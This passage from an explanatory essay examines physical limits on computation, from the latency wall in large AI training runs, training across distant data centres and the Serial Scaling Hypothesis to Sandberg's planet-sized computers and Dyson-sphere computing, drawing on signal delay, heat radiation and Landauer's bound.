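Doubling the batch, halving the number of blocks or halving the delay per multiplication would each allow four times as much. Squaring also magnifies any error in the assumptions, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

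Their simulations also show how far better hardware or larger batches would raise the point at which utilisation falls.

| Assumption for dense models on H100s | Size of run at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| Existing links and delays | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVIDIA's fastest links between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Fastest links and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
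| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays ten times shorter | 9 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Existing hardware, but batches that grow roughly as the cube root of computation | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

Faster batch growth alone would have a larger effect than any of the hardware improvements, raising the latency wall itself to as much as 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A training run of that size would take more energy than the world consumes in a year. If the exponent is instead 0.47, as in the rule B = 22.91 × D^0.47, and the other assumptions are unchanged, the same formula puts the wall at about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, two orders of magnitude above the original estimate.

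The number of blocks is just as uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that in past models the number of layers grew roughly as the 0.27th power of the number of parameters, but model builders don't have to follow this pattern. A wider, shallower model would need fewer steps per update, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance it would lose. They also assumed that training continues to use simple gradients. Methods that also account for how the gradient changes might allow much larger batches, but nobody has shown that they work in the largest runs.

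### How much of the delay is light

Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and takes 5 microseconds per kilometre. It could cover 1.8 kilometres in the 9 microseconds allowed for one multiplication. If the results have to cross 100 metres of fibre, the trip takes 0.5 microsecond, or 6% of that time. The rest is spent starting the calculation, reading memory and passing data through network hardware. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Erdil describes a fixed delay for loading and unloading data at every connection, so each extra connection on a longer route adds to the total.

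In this example, the latency wall would rise by only 12% if light were infinitely fast, but more than 300-fold if every other delay vanished. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut the 9-microsecond delay by more than a factor of ten. If the delay fell to 0.9 microseconds, the 100 metres of fibre would account for more than half of it, and designers would have to bring the GPUs closer together.

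Microsoft already builds its Fairwater data centres with two storeys to fit more chips into a smaller area, and its *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck in linking AI chips tightly. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that even tens of metres of extra fibre cause a measurable delay, because chips exchange results millions of times per training step. However, most of those exchanges happen in parallel. An extra 30 metres on each of 400 successive exchanges adds 60 microseconds to an update, less than 2% of the 3.6 milliseconds an update takes at the latency wall. Updates in present runs take far longer, so the added delay is an even smaller share of the total.

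### Training across several sites

Companies have begun to spread training over several sites, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest clusters. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites and Grok 3 at one. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre, which is longer than a whole update takes at the latency wall.

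Distant sites can train a model together because each update in a realistic run takes seconds. Epoch AI planned a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. A model with 72 trillion parameters would train on 2,000 trillion tokens, with 1.1 billion tokens per batch. The run would need 1.8 million updates, so finishing in 100 days would allow 4.8 seconds for each.

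The sites would split only the batch, so they would have to combine their gradients just once per update. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, 0.5% of the time available. Switches at the 23 sites would add less than a millisecond. Sending the gradients would take nearly 200 milliseconds, even over links that carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable. If computing stopped during the exchange, the run would take about 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the computers in them.

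Splitting individual layers between the sites would be far slower. If each of 400 successive multiplications had to wait 24 milliseconds for light, an update would take at least 9.6 seconds.

Bandwidth is a much greater obstacle for volunteers who train models over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives 60 million bits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, sending one gradient for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take more than seven months. Volunteers therefore use methods in which each site makes many updates alone before sharing its results. Import AI (2025) describes one such method, DiLoCoX, for models of about 100 billion parameters, and says such work is substantially closing the gap with ordinary training. Epoch AI still thinks internet projects are unlikely to assemble as much computing power as the leading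 companies this decade.

Engineers prefer a single site when they can get enough power, because it is simpler to run and has fewer links that can fail. Epoch AI listed several campuses planned for more than a gigawatt, including one in Wyoming designed to grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to spread their clusters over several sites once they need more than 10 gigawatts.

### Generating tokens one at a time

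During training, the text already exists, so all the tokens in a passage can go through a layer together. A model that writes new text must finish each token before starting the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for a model with 96 layers, a forward pass over a training passage of 32,768 tokens takes 96 steps in a row, while generating the same number of tokens takes 3,145,728.

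At 9 microseconds per multiplication, a model with 100 blocks needs at least 1.8 milliseconds per token, so it produces at most about 560 tokens per second. At that rate, a passage of 32,768 tokens takes about a minute and a million tokens take half an hour. The GPUs must also read the model's weights from memory for each new token. One Blackwell Ultra chip would take 12.5 milliseconds to read 100 billion 8-bit weights. Dividing the weights among 64 chips cuts this to 0.2 milliseconds but does not shorten the 1.8 milliseconds.

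This delay matters more now that many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Companies train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. GPUs at different sites can work on different attempts while exchanging little data. Epoch AI expects much of the computing power of a 10-gigawatt cluster to go into such attempts and into writing training text, both of which are easier to spread across sites than the training run it planned.

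Each attempt is still a long serial computation. If every update waits for an attempt of 100,000 tokens, each update takes at least three minutes, so at most about 44,000 updates fit in three months. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the latest update is ready, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part of a job limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If a fraction s of the work has to run in order and N processors share the rest perfectly, the job runs

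1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

times faster. With 5% serial work, 10 processors make a job 6.9 times faster, 100 make it 16.8 times faster and 1,000 make it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster.

Suppose a cluster takes one second to complete an update, and 3.6 milliseconds of that is unavoidable delay. A cluster a thousand times larger would finish the update 218 times faster, and an infinitely large one 278 times faster.

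John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger jobs, in which the serial part may be a smaller share of the work. This partly applies to AI. A larger model has more arithmetic in each layer for the GPUs to share, so present runs are far from the latency wall. But a larger model also needs more training text, and therefore more updates unless batches grow as fast as the text.

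### The classes P and NC

Amdahl's law treats the serial fraction as fixed, but a better algorithm can sometimes reduce it. Computer scientists therefore classify problems by how well the best possible algorithm would run in parallel.

P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in far fewer rounds. The number of rounds may grow no faster than a fixed power of log n, and the number of processors no faster than a fixed power of n. Adding n numbers is in NC, because adding in pairs takes only 20 rounds even for a million numbers. Like other abstract models of parallel computing, NC leaves out the time signals take to travel.

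Every problem in NC is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, meaning they have no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it. The best candidates are the P-complete problems. Any problem in P can be translated into any of these with little computation, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. A standard example is working out the output of a given network of logic gates for a given input. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, and no one knows how to avoid most of these sequential steps in every case.

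### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the class NC, which they call TC. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, more parallel computing is not enough and progress requires more sequential steps. They give four kinds of example.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete. Similarly, a general method for predicting how balls collide would have to predict the result of any calculation on Fredkin and Toffoli's ballistic computer, which computes with colliding balls.

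Liu and colleagues constructed artificial problems involving a sequence of decisions and proved that even choosing approximately the best action in them is inherently serial. Their last example, mathematical questions, relies on the resemblance between a school word problem, in which quantities depend on earlier quantities, and a network of gates that perform arithmetic.

A transformer that answers immediately performs the same number of steps in a row however long the question is, so it cannot solve inherently serial problems in general. If it writes out its reasoning, each token adds a pass through all the layers, and with enough tokens it can solve any problem in P. Liu and colleagues also proved that certain diffusion models, which produce an image or text by gradually removing noise, gain almost no serial depth from extra steps. The proof assumes that the model is well trained and that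 the size of its output stays fixed.

The hypothesis depends on the unproven assumption that P is larger than NC. Even if the assumption is true, the theory covers only the hardest cases and exact answers. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most cases in practice, or find a good enough approximation. For problems harder than P, the total work may grow so fast that serial depth hardly matters.

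The argument is weakest for school mathematics. P-completeness describes how a problem behaves as it grows without limit, but a typical school problem has only a few dependent steps. Parallel computers can also evaluate many long arithmetic expressions quickly if each intermediate result is used only once. The resemblance to a network of gates makes it plausible that some mathematical questions need long chains of steps, but we cannot infer from it how many do.

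### One long attempt or many short ones

Experiments with reasoning models give mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite Aggarwal and Welleck, who found that on four sets of mathematical problems, longer chains of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Liu and colleagues also cite a robot-control experiment in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units.

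*ParaThinker* (2025) reports the opposite for larger token budgets. Once extra tokens brought little improvement in a single chain, splitting the same number of tokens among several parallel chains worked better. The paper attributes the single chain's limit to "Tunnel Vision", in which a model cannot recover from a poor start. *AgentTTS* (2025) cites a related argument that long chains can corrupt correct intermediate results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning also does little for questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

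Parallel attempts work well if each has a reasonable chance of success. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. If one in a thousand succeeds, it takes about 2,300. For a problem that requires 30 correct guesses in a row, each with an even chance, it takes about 2.5 billion. The model must also recognise the correct answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this pattern in practice, where each further problem often takes exponentially more computation once parallel sampling has solved the easy ones, and argues that models must therefore put more work into individual answers.

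These results are compatible with the hypothesis but do not confirm it. A longer chain can help because the problem requires many dependent steps, or because the model notices and corrects a mistake. Liu and colleagues call for tests that vary serial and parallel computation separately.

If many valuable problems turn out to be inherently serial, the delay per step will matter more than the number of chips. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which builds on the hypothesis, describes strictly sequential training as close to the worst case for present hardware. Liu and colleagues recommend faster processors with less data movement, and cite Cerebras, which makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer. At 9 microseconds per step, a GPU cluster completes about 110,000 dependent steps per second, and light could cross a 30-centimetre wafer 9,000 times during each step.

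## A computer the size of a planet

Light takes a billionth of a second to cross a 30-centimetre silicon wafer and 42 milliseconds to cross a ball the size of the Earth. A computer that large could have far more memory and processors than any cluster, but its parts would wait longer for distant results, and each would have a smaller share of the surface through which to lose heat. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviewed these limits and sketched three very large machines. Enthusiasts had already named planet-sized computers "Jupiter brains", though they need not be as large as Jupiter or resemble a brain.

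### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Zeus, the planet-sized design, is a ball of diamond-like carbon 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Fusion reactors outside the ball supply its power, and a shield around it blocks radiation and holds radiators. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres wide and switch a trillion times a second. Light crosses a processor in one switching time, so each processor can work as a single unit.

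Each processor has about 100 links to others, and one link in a hundred leads to a distant part of the machine. These long links fill more than 99.9% of the ball, even if each is only a tenth of a micrometre thick. The processors form a shell 1,350 metres deep at the surface, where they are also easiest to cool.

Sandberg set the temperature at 4 kelvin. A ball of this size then radiates about 10 billion watts into space, where the background radiation is at 3 kelvin. This is about as much power as a 10-gigawatt training cluster uses. At Landauer's bound, it is enough for 2.6 × 10^32 erasures per second. Zeus performs about 5 × 10^40 operations per second, so it can erase only one bit for every 200 million operations, and almost all of its computation has to be reversible.

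Sending messages also uses energy. Zeus has about 2.5 × 10^30 links. If every transmitted bit lost kT of energy, the power budget would limit each link to about 70 bits per second, whereas Sandberg regards a million bits per second as modest. To reach that rate, the links would have to recover nearly all the energy in their signals, which no law of physics forbids.

The other two designs are a swarm of structures around a star, called Uranos, and a ball of quark matter, called Chronos.

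| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km | 100 km |
| Mass | 10^25 kg | 1.7 × 10^26 kg | 5 × 10^35 kg |
| Maximum memory | 7 × 10^45 bits | 2 × 10^50 bits | 5 × 10^61 bits |
| Operations per second | 5 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^45 | 10^85 |
| Power | 10^10 W | 3 × 10^25 W | 10^39 W |
| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^53 |
| Average signal delay | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes | 0.0003 seconds |

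The memory and speed of Zeus and Uranos in this table follow from the processor size and storage density that Sandberg assumed. His printed totals are higher than those assumptions allow. For example, he gives Zeus 5 × 10^37 processors, but the shell has room for only 5 × 10^28 of that size. However, the speeds could be higher than the table shows, because he counts one operation per processor per switching time, and a processor 0.3 millimetres wide could contain a great many smaller ones.

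Chronos would not work, because its mass has a Schwarzschild radius of about 700,000 kilometres and a 100-kilometre ball of that mass would be a black hole. The ball could not hold nearly enough spin to prevent the collapse in the way Sandberg had hoped.

The designs also rely on hardware forecasts from the 1990s. Ordinary chips then switched in about a nanosecond, and the fastest transistor that Sandberg cites took 7.8 trillionths of a second. The switching speed of Zeus comes from predictions for quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons, and its storage density comes from Eric Drexler's 1992 book on molecular machines. Markov noted in 2014 that quantum dots allow trillion-hertz switching but make communication over a distance harder, which is a serious drawback in a machine 18,000 kilometres wide. Different components would change the figures for memory and speed, but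 not how delay, heat and pressure grow with size.

### How delay, heat and pressure grow

Consider a solid ball of radius R and density ρ. Light takes a time 2R/c to cross it. If its surface is at temperature T, it radiates heat at a rate

4πR²σT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watt per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The number of parts grows with the volume, as R³.

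The pressure at the centre comes from the weight of all the layers above. At a distance r from the centre, only the mass closer in exerts a net pull, so gravity there has strength (4/3)πGρr. A layer of thickness dr adds a pressure of (4/3)πGρ²r dr. Adding up the layers from the centre to the surface gives

2πGρ²R²/3.

The table applies these formulas to two diamond balls with surfaces at 300 kelvin. Each cubic micrometre holds one part.

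| | Grows as | Radius 10 km | Radius 6,371 km (Earth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | R | 67 microseconds | 42 milliseconds |
| Heat radiated | R² | 5.8 × 10^11 W | 2.3 × 10^17 W |
| Central pressure | R² | 1.7 × 10^5 N/m² | 7.0 × 10^10 N/m² |
| Number of parts | R³ | 4.2 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^39 |
| Most erasures per part per second | 1/R | 48 | 0.075 |

A signal can cross the Earth-sized machine 23 times a second, but each part can erase a bit only once every 13 seconds, even at Landauer's bound.

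Pressure limits how large a solid machine can be. Sandberg estimated that diamond collapses when the work done by pressure in pushing two atoms together equals the energy needed to break their bond. This happens at about 1.6 × 10^11 newtons per square metre, which limits a diamond ball to a radius of 9,760 kilometres. Zeus is close to this limit. A material half as dense that withstood the same pressure would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross. Rotation, electric charge or streams of fast-moving pellets could in principle support something larger.

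With present hardware, cooling limits the machine much sooner. The Earth-sized ball can shed only about 0.0002 watts of heat per cubic metre, or 216 kilowatts per cubic kilometre, which is enough to run about 150 Blackwell Ultra chips in each cubic kilometre. The whole planet could perform 8 × 10^29 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At that rate it could do the arithmetic of a training run at the latency wall, 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP, in less than half a minute. But the run includes 880 billion multiplications that must be done one after another. If each one needed a result from the far side of the planet, the run would take about 1,200 years.

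### Parallel computing in three dimensions

No sensible programmer would make every step wait for the far side, but some results depend on data from all over the machine. The number of devices that can influence a processor within a time t grows at most as t³. A result that depends on n inputs in n separate devices therefore takes a time of at least order

n^(1/3).

Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, combined this bound with two others. For a problem with I inputs, K outputs and T operations in three dimensions, the number of steps grows at least as fast as the largest of

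I^(1/3), K^(1/3) and T^(1/4).

The third term is the fourth-root limit that applies to the total work. Fisher's example was multiplying two square grids of numbers. If each grid has 10,000 rows and columns, there are 200 million inputs, 100 million outputs and a trillion multiplications. The three terms come to about 585, 464 and 1,000, so the amount of work sets the limit. Leaving aside constant factors, the calculation needs at least about 1,000 steps in real space. An abstract parallel computer in which distance adds no delay would need about 15, one for the multiplications and 14 for adding the products in pairs.

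The gap becomes enormous when an algorithm relies on an exponential number of processors. In theory, a tree of processors can solve a hard puzzle quickly by trying every candidate answer at once. Each processor passes the problem on to two others, so after n rounds there are 2^n processors, each with its own candidate. Vitányi (1988), in *Locality, Communication and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, pointed out that 2^n processors fill a sphere whose radius grows as 2^(n/3), so the time for a signal to reach them also grows exponentially. With one processor per cubic micrometre, 130 rounds would produce a machine slightly larger than the Earth. At a nanosecond per round, the problem spreads through the tree in 130 nanoseconds in the abstract model, but light takes 23 milliseconds to get from the centre of the machine to its surface. Every ten further rounds would make the machine about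 ten times as wide.

Clever wiring does not help. One popular network, the binary n-cube, connects 2^n processors so that a message between any two needs at most n hops. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, joined its 65,536 processors in this way. Vitányi proved that in three dimensions the average wire in such a network is at least

7R/16n

long, where R is the radius of a sphere just big enough for the processors. He allowed the wires to have no thickness and to pass through anything. For the machine with 2^130 processors, the average wire would be at least 23 kilometres long, although neighbouring processors are a micrometre apart. Real cables take up space and push the processors further apart, as the long links in Zeus do.

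In *Horizons of Parallel Computation* (1993), Bilardi and Preparata concluded that once components reach their physical limits, the only kind of layout that can keep growing is a grid of modules of limited size, each linked to its neighbours. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) also treats such a grid as the densest possible packing of computation, assuming that a word of data occupies a fixed volume and takes a fixed time to move a fixed distance.

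A planet-sized computer would use most of its resources to move data. Bilardi (2024), in *Scalability of Architectures and Algorithms under Fundamental Constraints*, states that for most computations the share of resources used for processing approaches zero as machines grow and technology nears its physical limits. The average time to reach a random place in memory grows as the cube root of the memory's size, so a memory a thousand times larger takes ten times as long to reach. Programs can hide some of this delay. In matrix multiplication, for example, the order in which numbers are needed is fixed in advance, so the processor can have many requests under way at once. A program that must read each value to get the location of the next has to wait for every read.

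### Why surface cooling favours reversible machines

Suppose a machine generates P watts of heat in every cubic metre and loses it only by radiation from its surface. Setting (4/3)πR³P equal to 4πR²σT⁴ gives its greatest radius,

R = 3σT⁴/P.

A later blog post by Sandberg, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates how large a ball of computing material could be at 3,600 kelvin, the highest temperature it allows for molecular matter. A ball that generated 100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, in line with ordinary processors, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the limit would be 2 kilometres.

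If every operation erases a bit, the total rate of operations can grow only as fast as the surface, as R². Beyond a certain size, extra depth adds parts but no speed, because every part has to slow down to keep the machine cool. A reversible machine fares better. Its loss per operation falls in proportion to its speed s, so the heat from each part grows as s² and the heat from the whole machine as R³s². This has to stay within what the surface can radiate, which grows as R², so s must fall as 1/√R. The total rate of operations then grows as

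R³ × R^(-1/2) = R^(5/2).

Doubling the radius lets the irreversible machine perform 4 times as many operations per second and the reversible one 5.7 times as many. The reversible machine's advantage is small for a chip but large for a planet. If each part of the Earth-sized machine loses 4.9 × 10^-18 joule per operation at a billion operations a second, as in the example of the slowly charged wire, and this loss keeps falling as the part slows down, each part could perform about 210 operations per second. If it erased a bit with each operation, it could perform only one every 13 seconds, even at Landauer's bound. If it switched abruptly like CMOS, it could perform one about every 13 days.

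Present transistors could not achieve this, because they leak while they wait. A planet-sized machine would need switches that hardly leak at all.

Slow operation has an even greater advantage if the builder can keep adding material. In Sandberg's post, a ball of quantum-dot circuits running at full speed can have a radius of 470 metres. Slowing it to about 3% of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The slower machine has a billion times the volume and performs about 30 million times as many operations per second.

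Pumping coolant through the interior lets a machine use radiators larger than its own surface. Sandberg suggested that a planet-sized machine could have a ring of large radiator sails in orbit, connected to the ground by pipes. But the coolant pipes inside the machine leave less room for circuits. According to the formula in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, circuits running at full speed could fill less than 1% of a ball with a radius of one kilometre, while circuits slowed to 3% of full speed could fill 86%. In larger balls, the share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the radius.

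Pumping coolant also takes energy. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called Jupiter brains obsolete because a solid one would waste most of its energy on moving coolant and would melt if it tried to use the full output of a star. His objection is strong against a hot machine that erases bits freely, but much weaker against Zeus, which produces only 10 billion watts and keeps its processors in a thin layer under the surface.

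The machine's operating temperature is another design choice. The heat a surface can radiate grows as T⁴ and the minimum heat per erasure grows as T, so a hotter machine can erase more bits per second, roughly as T³. At 300 kelvin, Zeus could erase about 600,000 times as many bits per second as at 4 kelvin, but it would need nearly 50 million times the power. Heat also causes errors. With an energy barrier of 10^-19 joule, typical of a molecular bond, warming a machine from 300 to 600 kelvin makes thermal errors about 180,000 times as likely, while the surface radiates only 16 times as much heat. Sandberg found that a nearly reversible machine, which erases bits mainly to correct errors, can be largest at an intermediate temperature. A colder machine cannot get rid of the heat from correcting errors caused by cosmic rays and faults, while thermal errors dominate in a warmer one.

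### A mind's size and its speed

A human brain is about 10 centimetres across, and its faster signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so they cross it in about a millisecond. Other delays in the brain reach 100 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in one millisecond and 30,000 kilometres in 100, so a mind whose signals travelled at the speed of light could be far larger than a brain and have the same internal delays. If it thought faster, all its delays would have to shrink in proportion.

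| Speed relative to a human | Span for a 1 ms delay | Span for a 10 ms delay | Span for a 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 km | 3,000 km | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 300 m | 3 km | 30 km |
| 1,000,000 | 30 cm | 3 m | 30 m |

Sandberg reasoned that the mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so he used the longest delay and concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres. If thinking also depends on tighter coordination between distant regions, the shorter delays apply and the maximum span is hundreds or thousands of kilometres. In optical fibre, every span in the table shrinks by a third.

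An Earth-sized computer could therefore run one human-like mind at roughly human speed. If the mind ran a million times faster, getting an answer from the far side would take 85 milliseconds, which it would experience as nearly a day. A larger computer would give such a mind more memory and more helpers, but would not let it think faster.

### One mind or many

Whether a planet-sized machine could be one mind depends on how closely the parts of a mind must work together. Sandberg's measure is the ratio of signal delay to processing time, which is about 1 for a human brain and 40 billion for Zeus. On a scale where one switching time in Zeus lasts a second, a message between two of its processors takes about 1,300 years on average.

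Sandberg nevertheless thought that a very large mind could remain unified, because the human mind already works on several timescales. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones intervene to regulate them. People attribute actions to their conscious mind even when lower levels began them several hundred milliseconds earlier. They can also still feel like one person after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Sandberg conjectured that more such levels would allow much larger minds. The highest levels would be slow but would still feel that they were acting in real time.

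A hierarchy like this could fit into Zeus. If each level were ten times as wide as the one below and ran at a tenth of its speed, about eleven levels would connect a single processor to the whole ball. The top level could act as one unit about 17 times a second, a reasonable pace by human standards. But delays in the brain cover a small range, and Sandberg extended the analogy over ten orders of magnitude. Feeling unified is also different from making decisions together. The top level could guide the lower ones only by setting general aims, because each processor would switch about 60 billion times before the top level could act once.

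In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg allowed for either a single intellect spread over billions of processors or a society of minds in virtual worlds. He also calculated that slowing a machine down to let it grow makes it less unified. The regions that can stay synchronised become larger, but the machine grows by a larger factor, so it contains more of them. A ball slowed to 3% speed has about 30,000 times as many such regions as the small, fast one. The outside world might seem to move at a convenient pace for a civilisation in such a machine, but appear frozen to its individual members.

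The shell of Zeus could store 7 × 10^27 people if it contained nothing but memory. This assumes 10^18 bits per person, based on *Pigs in Cyberspace*, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the equivalent of a human brain fits into less than 10^15 bits, or 10^18 with a simulated body and surroundings. Cooling would limit each person to about 37,000 bit erasures per second, so they would have to think almost entirely reversibly or spend most of their time inactive.

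If the minds in an Earth-sized machine ran at human speed, its two halves could consult each other several times a second and act on a shared plan. At a million times that speed, two regions that made their own decisions for one minute would each have almost two years of separate experience. They could still cooperate, as distant offices once did by letter, but it would be hard to regard them as one mind.

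The two arrangements also suit different work. A planet full of fast, separate minds could examine a vast number of independent possibilities, but a single long chain of reasoning would run best in a small region, because a signal can cross a computer 3 metres wide 100 million times per second and a planet-sized one only 23 times. Sandberg predicts in his post that any planet-sized system will either compute reversibly or consist mostly of passive storage, because processors tend to be hot and small.

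## A computer powered by a whole star

An Earth-sized ball at 300 kelvin can radiate about 2 × 10^17 watts, which limits the power of any computer built into it. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, more than a billion times as much. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might capture nearly all of its star's light by surrounding the star with structures, now called a Dyson sphere. The sphere has to radiate the same power back into space. Running a computer of this kind colder lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit but requires larger radiators.

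### Erasures from the Sun's whole output

A rigid shell around the Sun would be unstable, so Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, modelled a swarm of satellites. Each has a flat collector facing the Sun and a radiator of the same size facing away. If the satellites spend the Sun's whole output L on erasures at Landauer's bound, they can erase

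L/(kT ln 2)

bits per second, or 1.3 × 10^47 at 300 K. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives about 10^47 for a structure near 290 K that uses 90% of the light.

The radiators determine how large the swarm has to be. At radius R and temperature T they give off 4πR²σT⁴. Setting this equal to L gives

R = √(L/4πσ) / T².

At 300 K the radius is 1.7 astronomical units (AU), a little beyond the orbit of Mars. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The last column of the table is based on Wright's estimate that a layer one centimetre thick at 1 AU would need roughly the mass of the Earth.

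| Temperature | Erasures per second | Radius | Crossing time | Mass of a 1 cm layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.0 × 10^46 | 0.15 AU | 2.6 minutes | 0.02 Earths |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 3 Earths |
| 100 K | 4.0 × 10^47 | 15 AU | 4.3 hours | 240 Earths |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10^48 | 172 AU | 2 days | 30,000 Earths |

Cooling the swarm from 300 K to 30 K allows ten times as many erasures, but the swarm must be a hundred times as wide, with 10,000 times the area. It gains from cooling because its larger radiators release heat directly into cold space. A refrigerator in a warm room brings no such gain, because the room stays at the same temperature.

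In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Wright points out that a larger sphere is colder, so it turns more of the sunlight into useful work and needs less energy per computation. The gain in useful work soon runs out, since an ideal engine at 300 K already converts about 95% of the light. The energy per computation keeps falling as the sphere grows, but Wright calculates that doubling a sphere's mass raises its computing rate by only about 20%. All the planets together have about 450 times the mass of the Earth, so even if builders could use all of it, a sphere large enough to be at 30 K would have a shell only about 0.15 millimetres thick.

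Wright concludes that a swarm of satellites too small to surround the star should orbit as close to it as its components can tolerate. A satellite at a tenth of the distance receives a hundred times as much light. It also runs about three times as hot, so each erasure takes about three times the energy, but it can still erase about 30 times as many bits per second.

Signal delays in the swarm would be far longer than in a planet-sized machine. With chips as efficient as Blackwell Ultra, the swarm at 300 K could perform 1.4 × 10^39 FLOP per second. At that rate, the arithmetic of a training run at the latency wall would take 17 nanoseconds. But if each of the run's 880 billion successive multiplications needed a result from the far side of the swarm, the run would take 48 million years, or almost 5 billion years at 30 K. The swarm would be much more useful for many separate jobs, each confined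 to a small group of neighbouring satellites.

### Corrections to the simple estimate

The figures in the table use energy divided by temperature as the entropy of the outgoing heat. Thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than that, which allows a third more erasures. Sunlight also brings in some entropy, which reduces the number of erasures by about 5% at 300 K. With both corrections, Wright's formula gives 1.7 × 10^47 erasures per second.

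Other corrections lower the figure. A heat engine running at a practical speed converts less of the sunlight, which would reduce the number of erasures at 300 K by about a fifth. Satellites on random orbits shade one another. If their total area equals that of a full sphere, they catch only 63% of the light, and catching 95% takes three times the area. Wright also assumes that the satellites send no heat back towards the star, which would require devices that let light through differently in each direction. He ignores the faint radiation that fills space, now at about 3 K, although it prevents a swarm from cooling below that temperature.

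These corrections change the number of erasures by much less than a factor of ten and barely affect the tradeoff between temperature and delay. Reversible computing could make a bigger difference, though Wright notes that a reversible Dyson sphere would still have to get rid of the entropy from correcting errors.

### Nested shells

Bradbury proposed surrounding a star with several shells, each powered by the waste heat of the one inside it. He called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) argues for this design. The 300 K waste heat from one swarm can drive an engine in a larger swarm at 100 K.

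Wright shows that this brings no advantage if the computers already work at Landauer's bound. Each erasure then adds k ln 2 of entropy to the energy flowing outwards. The entropy that the whole system can add depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. For a shell at 300 K inside one at 30 K, the erasure rates are proportional to

(1/300 − 1/5,772) and (1/30 − 1/300),

where 5,772 K is the temperature of the Sun's surface. Added together, the two terms in 1/300 cancel, which leaves the rate of a single shell at 30 K. The inner shell can perform about a tenth of the erasures, but the outer one then has to perform that many fewer.

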